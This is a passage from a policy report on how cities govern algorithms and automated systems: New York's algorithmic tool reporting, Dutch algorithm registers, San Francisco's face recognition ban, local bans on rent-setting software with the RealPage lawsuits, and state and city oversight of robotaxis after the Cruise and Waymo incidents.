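New York started earlier than Amsterdam and Helsinki but took longer to publish anything useful. Mayor Bill de Blasio's task force on automated decision systems began work in 2018. It took nearly a year to meet in public and a year and a half to produce its report, according to City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI*. De Blasio created the post of algorithms management and policy officer at the task force's suggestion. The city cut the post in 2022 under Mayor Eric Adams and gave its duties to the new Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI).

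Local Law 35 requires city agencies to report each year on the algorithmic tools they have used. OTI includes a tool in the report if it uses AI, predictive analytics or a similar method to make or assist decisions that materially affect the public, such as decisions about their rights, safety or access to services. A program that predicts when a city truck will need repairs would probably not qualify, because it has little direct effect on the public.

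The number of reported tools has nearly tripled in three years, as NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) shows:

| Year | Agencies reporting tools | Tools reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 11 | 31 |
| 2023 | 14 | 46 |
| 2024 | 13 | 55 |
| 2025 | 19 | 86 |

The increase could mean that agencies are using more tools, reporting more of them, or both. For 2025, the health department reported 17 tools, the mayor's office 12 and the police three. Another 39 agencies, including the departments of buildings, finance and probation, took part but reported none.

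Some of New York's entries are more specific than Amsterdam's for Smart Check. The Administration for Children's Services, for example, uses a model to predict which children in open investigations are most likely to suffer physical or sexual abuse within two years. The agency conducts about 50,000 investigations a year but can give only 3,000 an extra quality review, so it reviews those with the highest predicted risk. According to the entry, the agency trained the model on about 815,000 records from 2012 to 2022, and the staff who handle or review a case do not see its score.

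The entry does not list all the model's variables. City & State reported that the agency had come under scrutiny for a tool, apparently this one, that considered neighborhood and family size, which are related to poverty. The entry mentions neither factor. It also gives no error rates, so a parent could learn from it that the model exists but not how often it is wrong.

Public comments have improved the reports at least once. In summer 2025, OTI held four meetings in Queens libraries, each with 10 to 30 people. It then asked agencies for more detail about their data and vendors, how independently each tool works, and how often they use it. This is clear evidence that residents changed what the city discloses, but it doesn't show that they changed any of the tools.

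### The Comptroller and the new office

The state comptroller's office, which later criticized enforcement of the hiring law, also audited the city's own use of AI. Its first audit, published in 2023, found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to AI governance. By April 2026 the city had only partly carried out the audit's recommendations, according to a follow-up described in City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). It had defined AI, set up a steering committee, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI and begun assessing risks. But some of these assessments were voluntary, and the city had no formal process for handling public concerns.

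The city also had no complete inventory of its AI tools. It relied on agencies to report their own, so the 86 tools in the latest report are best understood as a minimum. Some of the missing tools may fall outside Local Law 35, which covers only software with a material effect on the public. But without a fuller inventory, nobody can check whether agencies are leaving out tools they should report.

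In late 2025 the New York City Council unanimously passed three bills, together called the GUARD Act. According to the council, they create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to review the tools agencies use, take public input and order corrective action. The office must also set basic standards for AI that affects the public and publish a list of the systems it assesses before agencies deploy them. This would be a major change from Local Law 35, because someone outside the agency would examine its tools and could order it to fix them.

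Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, supported the bills but wanted them to specify standards for using AI and criteria for audits. John Paul Farmer, chief technology officer under de Blasio, questioned whether City Hall would give the office real influence and whether the office could review tools quickly enough for agencies.

The office was due by June 2026. City Hall told City & State that summer that it was moving ahead and had budgeted six positions. By August, two months after the deadline, it had announced nothing further about the office's work or plans, and there was no public evidence that the office was operating. With all six positions filled, the office would have one employee for every 14 tools in the latest report, not counting any that agencies had failed to disclose.

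### Whether disclosure changed conduct

The best evidence on how people use registers comes from the Netherlands. For *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) interviewed 27 people at public organizations, oversight authorities and watchdog groups, and analyzed 33 policy documents. The authorities and watchdogs did not find the registers useful. One likely reason is that only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment, a figure from the study that Peljto and colleagues cite.

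Nieuwenhuizen nevertheless found that registers may help inside government, because officials filling in an entry have to consider whether an algorithm is justified, what its legal basis is and how they manage its risks. Nieuwenhuizen calls this "a meaningful box-ticking exercise". Lisette Kalshoven, who leads Amsterdam's digital rights team, similarly told Digital Government that being open about an algorithm pushes an organization "to stay critical". These accounts are plausible, but they come mostly from interviews, and some of the people involved have an interest in the registers' success. They don't show how many algorithms officials improved or rejected as a result.

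The television program Nieuwsuur asked several Dutch ministries how complete the national register was, according to a note from the education ministry, the Ministerie van OCW. A public register at least gives reporters a promise they can hold officials to. But both the Smart Check reporters and Bits of Freedom made records requests to get detailed information about the algorithms themselves. People can learn from an entry what to ask for, but they may still need a legal right to the documents.

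Cities have also stopped using some systems after registering them. Amsterdam's holiday-rental model, one of the first three entries in the city's register, is now marked "out of use", with no reason listed. The city might have found it unfair, replaced it with better software or stopped needing it. If agencies had to explain why they retired an algorithm, researchers could begin to tell whether public criticism contributed.

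So far, there is reasonable evidence that registration makes some officials more careful, but little evidence that it changes how algorithms treat residents. Registers are cheap, so the effect on officials may be enough to justify keeping them, but a city that wants to prevent harm should spend more on testing. It could also make registration more useful by publishing an entry before a pilot begins, while residents can still influence the design, and adding the results when the pilot ends. Amsterdam already had the results to add for Smart Check.

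## Whether city bans on face recognition and rent-setting software hold

Unlike audits and registers, which usually leave an algorithm in use, a ban is meant to stop its use. San Francisco has passed two well-known bans. Its 2019 ban on face recognition binds only city departments, and the city's police have sometimes asked other agencies to run searches for them. Its 2024 ban on certain rent-setting software binds private landlords and vendors. The largest vendor changed its product in response, but nobody has shown that rents fell.

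### San Francisco's rules for its own departments

Face recognition software identifies a person, or confirms their identity, by comparing a picture of their face with stored images. San Francisco's supervisors voted 8–1 in May 2019 to ban city departments, including the police, from using it. San Francisco was the first American city to do so, according to Engadget's *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition* (2019). A coalition of civil rights groups called the technology "incompatible with a healthy democracy" in ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban*. The ban changed little for the police at first, because they had stopped testing face recognition in 2017, according to Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Use of facial recognition technology banned in San Francisco*.

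The ban is one clause of a longer ordinance on surveillance technology, which also covers tools such as license-plate readers. A department that wants one of these tools must write a policy for its use. According to the San Francisco Police Department, the city's Committee on Information Technology, the department itself, the mayor, the city attorney and the Board of Supervisors must all approve each policy. The department then reports on the technology every year. No policy can authorize face recognition.

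This process takes time and staff. In 2019 the police expected to need two to four more employees to comply. Five years later, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors was still amending the rules for existing technology that had no approved policy.

San Francisco has also loosened its ordinance. The Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition, Retention, and Use of Surveillance Technology* (2019), an amendment passed seven months after the ban, let departments acquire and keep devices containing face recognition under certain conditions. Without it, the city might have had to give up smartphones that unlock with face recognition. The amendment also prevented people from suing over violations that the city corrected promptly after receiving notice.

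In March 2024, San Francisco voters approved Proposition E, which gave the police more freedom to use surveillance tools. Before, the police could not use a new tool unless the supervisors approved it. Under the current Administrative Code, they can use one for up to a year before submitting a policy, and can keep using it after that unless the supervisors vote to reject the policy. The code also exempts police cameras and drones from the approval process. The face recognition ban applies "notwithstanding" the rest of its chapter of the code, so it probably still covers software that analyzes footage from those cameras, but a lawyer could argue otherwise.

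### Searches by other agencies

Reuters counted about two dozen state and local governments that restricted face recognition between 2019 and 2021, including Oakland, Boston and Minneapolis. Most of these laws, like San Francisco's, applied to public agencies, but Portland, Oregon, also restricted private businesses.

A city ban does not remove anyone's picture from state or federal databases. According to Fortune (2019), one FBI system held about 411 million photos, and half of American adults were in a database that police could search. A detective in a city with a ban may therefore be able to get around it by asking a colleague elsewhere to run a search.

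The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had asked outside agencies for at least five face recognition searches since the city's ban, none of which produced a match. A police spokesman said the requests had violated the ordinance, but the department faced no consequences from the city. In Austin, Texas, which restricted the technology in 2020, officers had received the results of at least 13 searches from a neighboring police force. These are small numbers for large police departments, so the bans may well have prevented many searches. But the counts include only the requests that reporters could find in police records.

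New Orleans banned face recognition in December 2020, then in July 2022 allowed police to use it to investigate violent crime. In 2025 the Washington Post reported that the city's police had also been receiving live alerts when a private camera network recognized wanted people on the street. Baltimore let its temporary ban expire at the end of 2022. That ban had covered private businesses but not the police.

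Other cities have become more cautious about surveillance. In November 2026, San Diego's council voted to remove the city's license-plate readers and camera-equipped streetlights. Several members had changed their minds amid concerns about privacy and abuse by police (Hindmon and Rusch, 2026, *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*).

### How shared software can align rents

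Many owners of large apartment buildings use software that recommends a rent for each apartment. The main vendor is RealPage, a Texas company. By the end of 2024, its programs helped set rents for nearly one in four apartments in multifamily buildings, according to an estimate in the White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024).

A shared rent-setting program could raise rents even if the owners who use it never speak to each other. Suppose two neighboring buildings each have 100 apartments and 95 tenants who pay $2,000 a month. If building A alone raises its rent to $2,100 and six tenants leave, its monthly income falls from $190,000 to $186,900, so its owner would keep the old rent. But if four of those six move into empty apartments in building B, they pay $8,000 a month there, and the two buildings together earn $4,900 more than before. If both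 buildings raise their rents, those four tenants have no reason to move, so each building loses only two tenants and takes in $195,300. A program designed to maximize the buildings' combined income would therefore recommend the increase to both owners.

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, tested whether actual rents fit this pattern, using data on buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, landlords who used the software charged less than similar landlords without it and had fewer empty apartments. During the recovery, they charged more and had more empty apartments. The lower rents in the recession suggest that the software helps landlords respond to the market, but the higher rents in the recovery could come from either responsiveness or coordination.

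To separate the two, the researchers built a model of how renters in ten cities choose apartments. The model fit actual rents better when it assumed that landlords using the same program maximized their joint profit than when it assumed that each maximized its own. They found no significant sign of coordination between users of different programs. They estimate that coordination added $25 a month to the average rent in 4.2 million apartments. They had no access to the algorithms, so they can't explain how the coordination arises, and they take no position on whether it was illegal.

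Other work is less conclusive. A project at the UC Berkeley School of Information found that RealPage use predicted higher rents. But rents did not rise further after RealPage bought its main competitor in 2017, as they might have if the software coordinated prices. The purchase is a weak test because RealPage kept the two products' data separate. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues are still investigating how much of the rent increase could come from better information alone (*Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, 2026).

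### What the rent ordinances prohibit

San Francisco's *Use and Sale of Algorithmic Devices Prohibited* bans software that analyzes competitors' nonpublic data to advise a landlord on rents or on whether to leave an apartment empty. Nonpublic data might include the rents tenants actually pay, rather than advertised rents. The law does not limit how much a landlord can charge or prohibit all pricing software. Each apartment and each month counts as a separate violation, which carries a penalty of up to $1,000. A landlord who used a banned program for 100 apartments for a year could owe $1.2 million, more than twice the yearly maximum that researchers calculated for New York's hiring law.

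Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026) lists similar ordinances in 13 cities and one county. These are some of the main ones:

| City | In force | Main penalty or remedy | Cases as of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | October 2024 | Up to $1,000 per apartment per month | Tenant against Greystar |
| Philadelphia | February 2025 | $2,000 per violation or triple damages | Tenants against Willow Bridge, RealPage and Greystar |
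| Providence | May 2025 | Up to $500 per day per violation | City against Audubon Capital Partners |
| San Diego | June 2025 | Up to $1,000 per violation | Tenant against UDR |
| Seattle | July 2025 | Up to $7,500 per violation | Tenants against Essex, UDR, RealPage and Yardi |
| Berkeley | January 2026 | Up to $1,000 per apartment per month | None listed |
| Minneapolis | March 2026 | Tenants can sue | None listed |

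Tenants brought most of these cases, and Providence was the only city to sue a landlord. When tenants can sue, a city does not need a large enforcement staff, which New York lacked for its hiring law. But the main wave of lawsuits came in July and August 2026, almost two years after San Francisco's ban took effect, and it is too early to know whether tenants will win.

Los Angeles may take a different approach from cities that ban rent-setting software. Its council voted unanimously in November to have housing staff report on ways to regulate the software, according to *LA City Looks to Regulate Rent-Setting Technology* (2026). The original motion called for safeguards, transparency and registration.

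### RealPage's free-speech suits

RealPage sued Berkeley in April 2025, shortly before the city's ban was due to take effect. The company called the ordinance a "sweeping and unconstitutional ban on lawful speech", according to GlobeSt's *San Diego Bans Use of Multifamily Rent Setting Algorithms* (2025). RealPage is in effect arguing that a recommended rent is advice, which the First Amendment protects. The city would reply that the ordinance regulates a business practice, even though the practice involves exchanging information.

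Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley declined to immediately block Berkeley's ban on AI rent-pricing software and asked for more information about the software (Bloomberg Law, *RealPage Unlikely to Halt City of Berkeley’s AI Rent Pricing Ban*, 2025). She also said that the First Amendment would not protect the software if landlords used it to fix prices (Miller, *RealPage fails to convince US judge to halt Berkeley’s AI rent pricing*, 2025).

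To limit its legal costs, Berkeley's council postponed the ban until March 2026 and negotiated with RealPage rather than wait for a final ruling. *Amendments to Ordinance Prohibiting the Sale or Use of Coordinated Pricing Algorithms* (Brown, 2025), a report by the city attorney, recommended changes that were expected to end the lawsuit. The council adopted them, and RealPage dropped the case in January 2026 and cannot bring the same claim again.

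City of Berkeley's *Ordinance No. 7,974-N.S* (2025), the earlier version, defined competitor data so broadly that it could include public or anonymous information. City of Berkeley's *Ordinance No. 7,992-N.S* (2025), the final version, covers only nonpublic data less than 90 days old. A vendor can train a model on such data, as long as the model doesn't use them as an input when it recommends a rent to a Berkeley landlord. The council also deleted a finding that the software had contributed to double-digit rent increases.

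Berkeley kept a narrower version of its ban, and no court decided whether the original was constitutional. Other cities can copy the final wording, but a vendor can also threaten another small city with an expensive lawsuit. San Diego had already tried to avoid such a lawsuit by drafting a narrower ordinance than Berkeley's first one.

RealPage has had more success against New York State, which in December 2025 prohibited landlords from using pricing algorithms to set rents. The company made its free-speech argument in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). A federal judge in Manhattan temporarily blocked enforcement after finding the company "marginally" likely to win on this point, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. The order blocks only part of the law, and the state has asked the judge to reconsider,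 according to Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*. Landlords in California and Pennsylvania can cite the order, but it does not bind courts there.

### The federal settlement and the state laws

In August 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage for reducing competition among landlords. The two sides announced a settlement in November 2025, under which RealPage would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing (Associated Press, *New limits for rent algorithm that prosecutors say let landlords drive up*, 2025). The settlement still needed a judge's approval.

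Its terms barred RealPage from using competing landlords' nonpublic data to recommend a rent, apart from narrow exceptions, and required any nonpublic data used to train its models to be at least 12 months old, according to Reed Smith's *Algorithmic pricing under pressure*. These terms are stricter than Berkeley's final ordinance, which permits older data in recommendations and sets no age limit for training data. But Berkeley's ordinance binds every vendor within the city, and these terms do not. *Rent Price Fixing?* (2025), by Morris, Manning & Martin, a law firm that advises landlords, told them that under these terms they could "move forward mostly with business as usual."

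Renters also sued RealPage and its customers. In fall 2026 a federal court approved a class settlement of nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). If Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate is right, that equals about three and a half months of the extra rent.

Cities banned rent-setting software before states did. When Minneapolis became the fourth city to pass a ban in March 2025, no state had one, according to Stateline's *Cities lead bans on algorithmic rent hikes as states lag behind* (2025). New York became the first state to pass one in October. New Jersey followed with its FAIR Act, as reported in WHYY's *New Jersey takes aim at rent-setting algorithms used by landlords*. California instead changed its antitrust law to cover shared pricing algorithms in any industry. The cities may have given these states a model, but the federal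 case and the tenants' lawsuits also pressured legislators.

### Whether software or rents changed

There is good evidence that San Francisco's ban changed RealPage's rent-setting software. In response to the ordinance, RealPage announced that customers could receive recommendations made without nonpublic competitor data. Multifamily Dive reported that the company was removing such data from its San Francisco recommendations and could do the same elsewhere. Bisnow's *RealPage Is Ready To Hit Back In The Fight Over Rent Pricing* reports that landlords have also begun demanding written promises from vendors not to use the data. The ordinance therefore helped create a product that landlords in other cities could use, although the federal lawsuit gave RealPage another reason to offer it.

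No published study seems to have measured the effect of a city ban on rents. The effect would be hard to detect in San Francisco, where RealPage has said its products serve only 10% of rental apartments, according to WRE News. If the software added $25 a month to those rents and the ban removed that increase, the city's average rent would fall by $2.50. A useful study would compare buildings that used the software with similar ones that did not, before and after the ban. It would also need to account for RealPage's changes elsewhere, since buildings in a city without a ban might also have switched to the new version.

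The ban might also miss the cause of the problem, because it restricts the software's data but not what the software is designed to maximize. In the example of the two buildings, a program using only advertised rents might recommend the same increase if it advised both owners and was designed to maximize their combined income. Nonpublic data would make its predictions more accurate, but nobody outside the companies knows how much the coordination depends on that data.

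### Enforcement and evasion

A ban should be easier to enforce than an audit requirement. Under New York's hiring law, an investigator has to judge how an employer uses a tool's score and whether the audit was sound. A tenant suing under a rent ordinance mainly has to show that the landlord used a prohibited program and, unlike most price-fixing plaintiffs, does not have to prove that landlords agreed to fix prices. Morgan Lewis, which advises landlords, warns them that the ordinances may offer "a simpler path to liability".

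But with each exception, enforcing a ban depends more on checking what data the software uses. A landlord's subscription to RealPage does not prove a violation, because the landlord may have turned off the nonpublic data. In Berkeley, a tenant might also have to prove that the data were less than 90 days old. Tenants cannot learn any of this from their leases. The recent lawsuits rely heavily on evidence from the earlier antitrust cases, and that evidence may be less useful against landlords who adopt new software. A registration system like the one Los Angeles is considering could help if landlords had to declare which program they use and what data it receives.

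Violations of San Francisco's face recognition ban are even harder to discover, because a suspect may never learn that a search took place and the police keep the records. The city has clear authority over its own officers, and a vendor has little basis for a free-speech claim when the city declines to use its product. But this authority achieves little if the city does not check whether officers comply. An independent office could review a sample of investigations each year and ask how the police identified each suspect.

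A ban on rent-setting software is much harder to evade by going outside the city than a ban on face recognition. A detective can email a photo to another county in seconds and have the search run there, but a city's rent rule applies to apartments in the city wherever the vendor's computers are. A landlord can avoid the rule only by switching to software that falls outside its definition, and sometimes the city wanted landlords to make that switch.

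The rent bans have also influenced higher levels of government more than the face recognition bans have. Vermont and Maine restricted police use of face recognition, but Virginia lifted its ban on use by local police after about a year, and California let a three-year ban on face recognition in police body cameras expire. One reason for the difference may be that a face recognition ban takes a tool away from police, who can point to crimes it might have solved, while most landlords can still use pricing software under the new rent laws.

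Critics of both kinds of ban argue that cities are giving up useful technology. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, said in 2019 that good oversight would be enough to make police use face recognition appropriately. *Algorithmic Rental Pricing is an Affordable Housing Solution* (Mason, 2026) blames a shortage of homes, not software, for high housing costs. *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws* (Terziev and Gulker, 2026) argues that vague and differing laws leave companies unsure what is legal.

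Software probably raises rents much less than the shortage of homes does, since even the estimated $25 is only about 1% of a $2,500 rent, but that doesn't justify letting landlords coordinate. A stronger objection to a ban is that the software led landlords to cut rents faster during the recession. Banning only the use of competitors' nonpublic data may keep some of this benefit, because landlords could still respond to public prices and their own vacancies.

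Instead of banning face recognition, a city can allow it with conditions, such as a supervisor's approval and a record of every search. Police could then use it in serious cases and might be less tempted to ask another agency to run searches for them. New Orleans adopted this approach, but its police still received face recognition alerts from the private cameras.

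## What San Francisco can and cannot do about robotaxis

San Francisco cannot license, cap or ban robotaxis, but it can treat them as traffic, control access to some of its property and press the state to act. The city's fire department reported driverless cars obstructing emergency crews about three years before state rules dealt with the problem, so the city noticed a harm that higher regulators had missed. But strong evidence indicates that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. If the city had been able to refuse them in 2023, it might have delayed that benefit.

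### Two agencies and two permits

A robotaxi company needs the DMV's approval to put its cars on the road and the CPUC's approval to carry paying passengers in them.

The DMV's process has three stages: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means use by the public. Under rules that took effect in stages from April 2026, makers of ordinary-sized cars must drive 50,000 miles in each testing stage, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). They must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the hardware, software and operations are safe.

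The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires each company to define an operational design domain, the set of areas, roads, weather and other conditions in which its cars are designed to drive themselves. The company must certify that the cars cannot drive themselves outside those conditions. The DMV approves the application if it is satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk" of death or injury. To add a new area, type of road or model of car, the company applies for an amendment and tests for at least 25,000 miles.

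In this process, the city's role is to receive a letter from the company. The company must tell local authorities which public roads it will use, when it will start, the days and times its cars will run, and whom to contact. It must do the same when it seeks an amendment, for example to start service in another city.

The CPUC leaves road safety to the DMV and concentrates on passengers. A company must hold a charter carrier's permit, insure its cars and write a passenger safety plan that explains, for example, how it will respond to hostile people outside the car and how a blind passenger will find the right one. The commissioners vote on a company's first application for driverless service. Staff can approve later changes if they fit within what the commission has already authorized. California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gives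 the dates of Waymo's four applications:

| Area | DMV approval | Application to the CPUC | CPUC approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | By December 2022 | December 12, 2022 | August 10, 2023 |
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 11, 2024 | January 19, 2024 | March 1, 2024 |
| More of the Bay Area, including San José | March 17, 2025 | March 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 |
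| More of Northern and Southern California, including San Diego | November 21, 2025 | January 28, 2026 | August 14, 2026 |

Anyone can protest an application within 20 days, but only on limited grounds, such as an error in the application or a conflict with the commission's orders. Disagreement with a policy the commission has already adopted is not a valid ground. San Diego's transit agency filed a protest in 2026, warning that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks and arguing that cities should have a say in whether the service comes to them. Commission staff replied that road safety was the DMV's responsibility and that local control belonged in the commission's separate rulemaking. The commission had dismissed similar objections in 2023. A city worried about stalled cars therefore has to persuade the DMV, which must consider the risk but does not need the city's consent.

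### What the city can still do

San Francisco has often used its right to comment. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, lists six submissions or presentations to the DMV and six to the CPUC between January 2023 and February 2026. Its most detailed proposal, from September 2025, is a five-stage permit system, which the city cannot impose itself. The stages run from operation with a safety driver to unrestricted service. A company would begin with limits on its area, fleet size and hours, and the regulator would lift them as the company met targets for collisions, unplanned stops and interference with emergency crews. If the company's performance got worse, the regulator could move it back a stage without revoking its permit.

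The city can also ask the CPUC to reconsider a decision and then challenge it in court. It tried both after the 2023 vote.

Its powers over traffic are more useful day to day. Companies must certify that their cars are designed to obey local traffic ordinances, and they must update the software by the time a new ordinance takes effect. A lower speed limit or a ban on left turns therefore applies to robotaxis too. Parking officers can ticket a driverless car without identifying a driver, and the Washington Post counted 589 parking tickets for Waymo in San Francisco in 2024, worth about $65,000. That is probably too little to change a large company's behavior, but it does discourage careless stopping a little.

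Street design can also keep robotaxis out of places where the city does not want cars. San Francisco closed much of Market Street, its main downtown street, to private cars in 2020. In 2025 Mayor Lurie let Waymo use it, along with some Uber and Lyft cars. The city could make this choice because the original restriction covered private cars in general. A rule that singled out robotaxis would be easier for a company to challenge.

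San Francisco can refuse robotaxis access to its airport because it owns the property. In September 2025 it gave Waymo a permit that required the company to test with a specialist at the wheel, then carry employees, and only then carry the public. This was roughly the kind of staged approval that the city could not impose on its streets. Even at the airport, the city depended on the state and Waymo, because most trips there are much slower without the freeway. When Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026, SFist (2026) warned holiday travelers that they could no longer take a Waymo to the airport by freeway.

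Finally, city officials can ask companies to limit service voluntarily. In November 2026, Waymo agreed to suspend its San Francisco service before a storm due to coincide with unusually high tides, according to *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026). The mayor announced the agreement but had no power to order the suspension. Companies are more likely to agree when they also want to avoid trouble, and Waymo's cars had already driven into floodwater in other states that year.

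### The 2023 vote and Cruise

By August 2023, the San Francisco Fire Department had logged 55 incidents that year in which driverless cars interfered with its work. Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson said the cars were "not ready for prime time". Cars stopped in front of fire engines, drove into emergency scenes and nearly ran over hoses. In January, firefighters smashed the window of a car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, to stop it from driving over their hoses.

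The CPUC nevertheless voted 3–1 on August 10 to let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. Commissioner John Reynolds, a former Cruise lawyer who voted in favor, conceded that the commission did not yet have the data to compare driverless cars with human drivers, but he thought the cars could make roads safer. The commission had asked mainly whether the companies met its requirements for passenger service, so a company with a good passenger safety plan could pass even if its cars blocked a fire station.

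The next evening, about ten Cruise cars stalled in the crowded North Beach neighborhood and blocked traffic. On August 16 the city asked the commission to suspend its approval. On August 17 a Cruise car collided with a fire truck on its way to an emergency, and the passenger in the car was hurt. The DMV responded the next day by asking Cruise to halve its fleet, which Cruise did.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the department, Cruise had first shown it video that ended before the dragging. Cruise soon stopped driverless service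 across the country, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

San Francisco kept contesting Waymo's approval. It applied for a rehearing in September 2023, and in November the commission changed parts of its decision but left the approval in place. The city then sued the commission in a state appeals court. These challenges did not stop Waymo, which was also serving Los Angeles within a few months.

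Cruise's fall supports part of the city's case, since the DMV found serious problems with the company less than three months after the CPUC approved its expansion. But the commission also approved Waymo's expansion that day, and Waymo's later safety record was much better than the city's warnings suggested.

### Two bills in Sacramento

State legislators responded to these events with two bills in 2024. Senate Bill 915, by State Senator Dave Cortese of San José, would have let cities pass their own robotaxi ordinances, including permit requirements, vehicle caps and restrictions on hours. It passed the Senate but died in the Assembly. The industry had argued, as the CPUC did in 2020, that companies would face different rules in every city.

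Assembly Bill 1777, by Phil Ting of San Francisco, left power over robotaxis with the state but gave local police and emergency crews specific ways to deal with them. Assemblymember Phil Ting's office (2024) said that April that police would be able to cite a robotaxi "just like a human behind the wheel". Companies would have to provide a phone line for first responders and keep their cars out of areas that officials marked off. The governor signed the bill in September 2024.

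Earlier versions of the bill required police to cite the manufacturer for a traffic violation, according to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1777* (2024). The final law lets an officer issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which the company must pass on to the DMV. A California State Assembly analysis shows that one version would also have let public agencies receive companies' collision data, but the summary of the final law mentions no such right. Legislators were much less willing to let cities punish companies or collect their own evidence than to let them report problems to the state.

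### The blackout of December 2025

The new law's main requirements did not apply until July 2026. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco. SFCTA reports that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled in traffic lanes or at intersections where the signals had gone dark. Workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and Waymo eventually suspended service.

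At least three cars directly hindered emergency crews. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout.

At a hearing held by the city's supervisors in March 2026, Waymo apologized and said that a surge in requests for remote help had slowed its responses to cars and emergency crews. A Waymo car normally drives itself but can request advice from a person in a distant office when a situation is confusing. This works well when only a few cars need help at once. But if, for example, 30 people could each answer one request a minute and a blackout generated 100 requests a minute, 700 cars would be waiting after ten minutes. Even if no new requests arrived, the last car would wait another 23 minutes, probably in the middle of a road.

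Waymo said it had changed its driving software, trained more of its emergency dispatchers and begun ranking problems by urgency. But it declined to tell the supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote staff it had for each car, or when it would have more capacity. The first two figures would have helped the city judge whether the same thing could happen after an earthquake. San Francisco could hold a hearing and embarrass the company, but it had no permit to withhold if Waymo didn't answer.

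### State rules since July 2026

Since July 1, 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law or a local traffic ordinance can issue a notice to its manufacturer. The notice lists the alleged violation, the time and place, and the license plate number, and the company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours. News coverage often called these notices tickets or citations, as in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026), but they carry no fine and matter only if the DMV uses them. For example, a hundred notices for the same illegal turn could reveal a software fault that a single notice might not, and the department could then restrict the company's permit. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the DMV can also demand information from manufacturers, and that companies that do not answer risk suspension.

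The rules for emergencies are stronger. Companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and each car needs a voice link to remote staff who can move it, stop it or let a first responder move it. A local emergency official can also send an electronic message marking an area that robotaxis must leave or avoid. The company has two minutes to pass this instruction to its fleet. The DMV, not the city, decides whether to penalize a company that fails to comply.

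This helps San Francisco because a fire captain no longer has to deal with each car that approaches a burning building. But the two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, not to the time the cars take to leave. A car that is waiting for remote help, as many were during the blackout, may not be able to move. The city must also set up the system in advance, because a company has up to 30 business days after an official gives notice to provide what the official needs to send these messages. If San Francisco gave notice on July 1, a company could have taken until the middle of August.

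Companies must also report more data to the DMV, including miles driven, system failures, hard braking, collisions and immobilizations (when a car gets stuck). This covers much of what city transport officials had complained was missing from federal data. Miles driven are especially useful because 50 stalled cars a month might be a good record for a fleet that drives five million miles but a terrible one for a fleet that drives 50,000. San Francisco will still depend on what the state publishes and how quickly it does so.

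### The Fourth of July and the freeway restriction

Three days after the emergency rules took effect, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). Others stopped in traffic lanes, and city shuttle buses were caught in the gridlock.

Lurie considers the industry good for the local economy. But in a letter to the state's transportation secretary, he argued that regulating for "typical conditions is no longer enough" and that companies should have to show they can cope with crowds and changing traffic before they operate at major events. Waymo replied that it had successfully served other large events, including World Cup matches. Even if that is true, a company with a good record could still do serious harm at a later event if its cars blocked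 the only route for an ambulance.

The state acted more forcefully in November, over a different problem. Waymo had already taken its cars off freeways in May, after they drove past closure signs into construction zones. It also recalled about 4,000 vehicles after 13 such incidents, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. Freeway service resumed later in the year. On November 5, three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

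On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on California freeways. A spokesperson told KQED (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026) that the cars' repeated entries into construction zones posed an "imminent hazard", the phrase the new rules use for immediate restrictions. Before lifting the order, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

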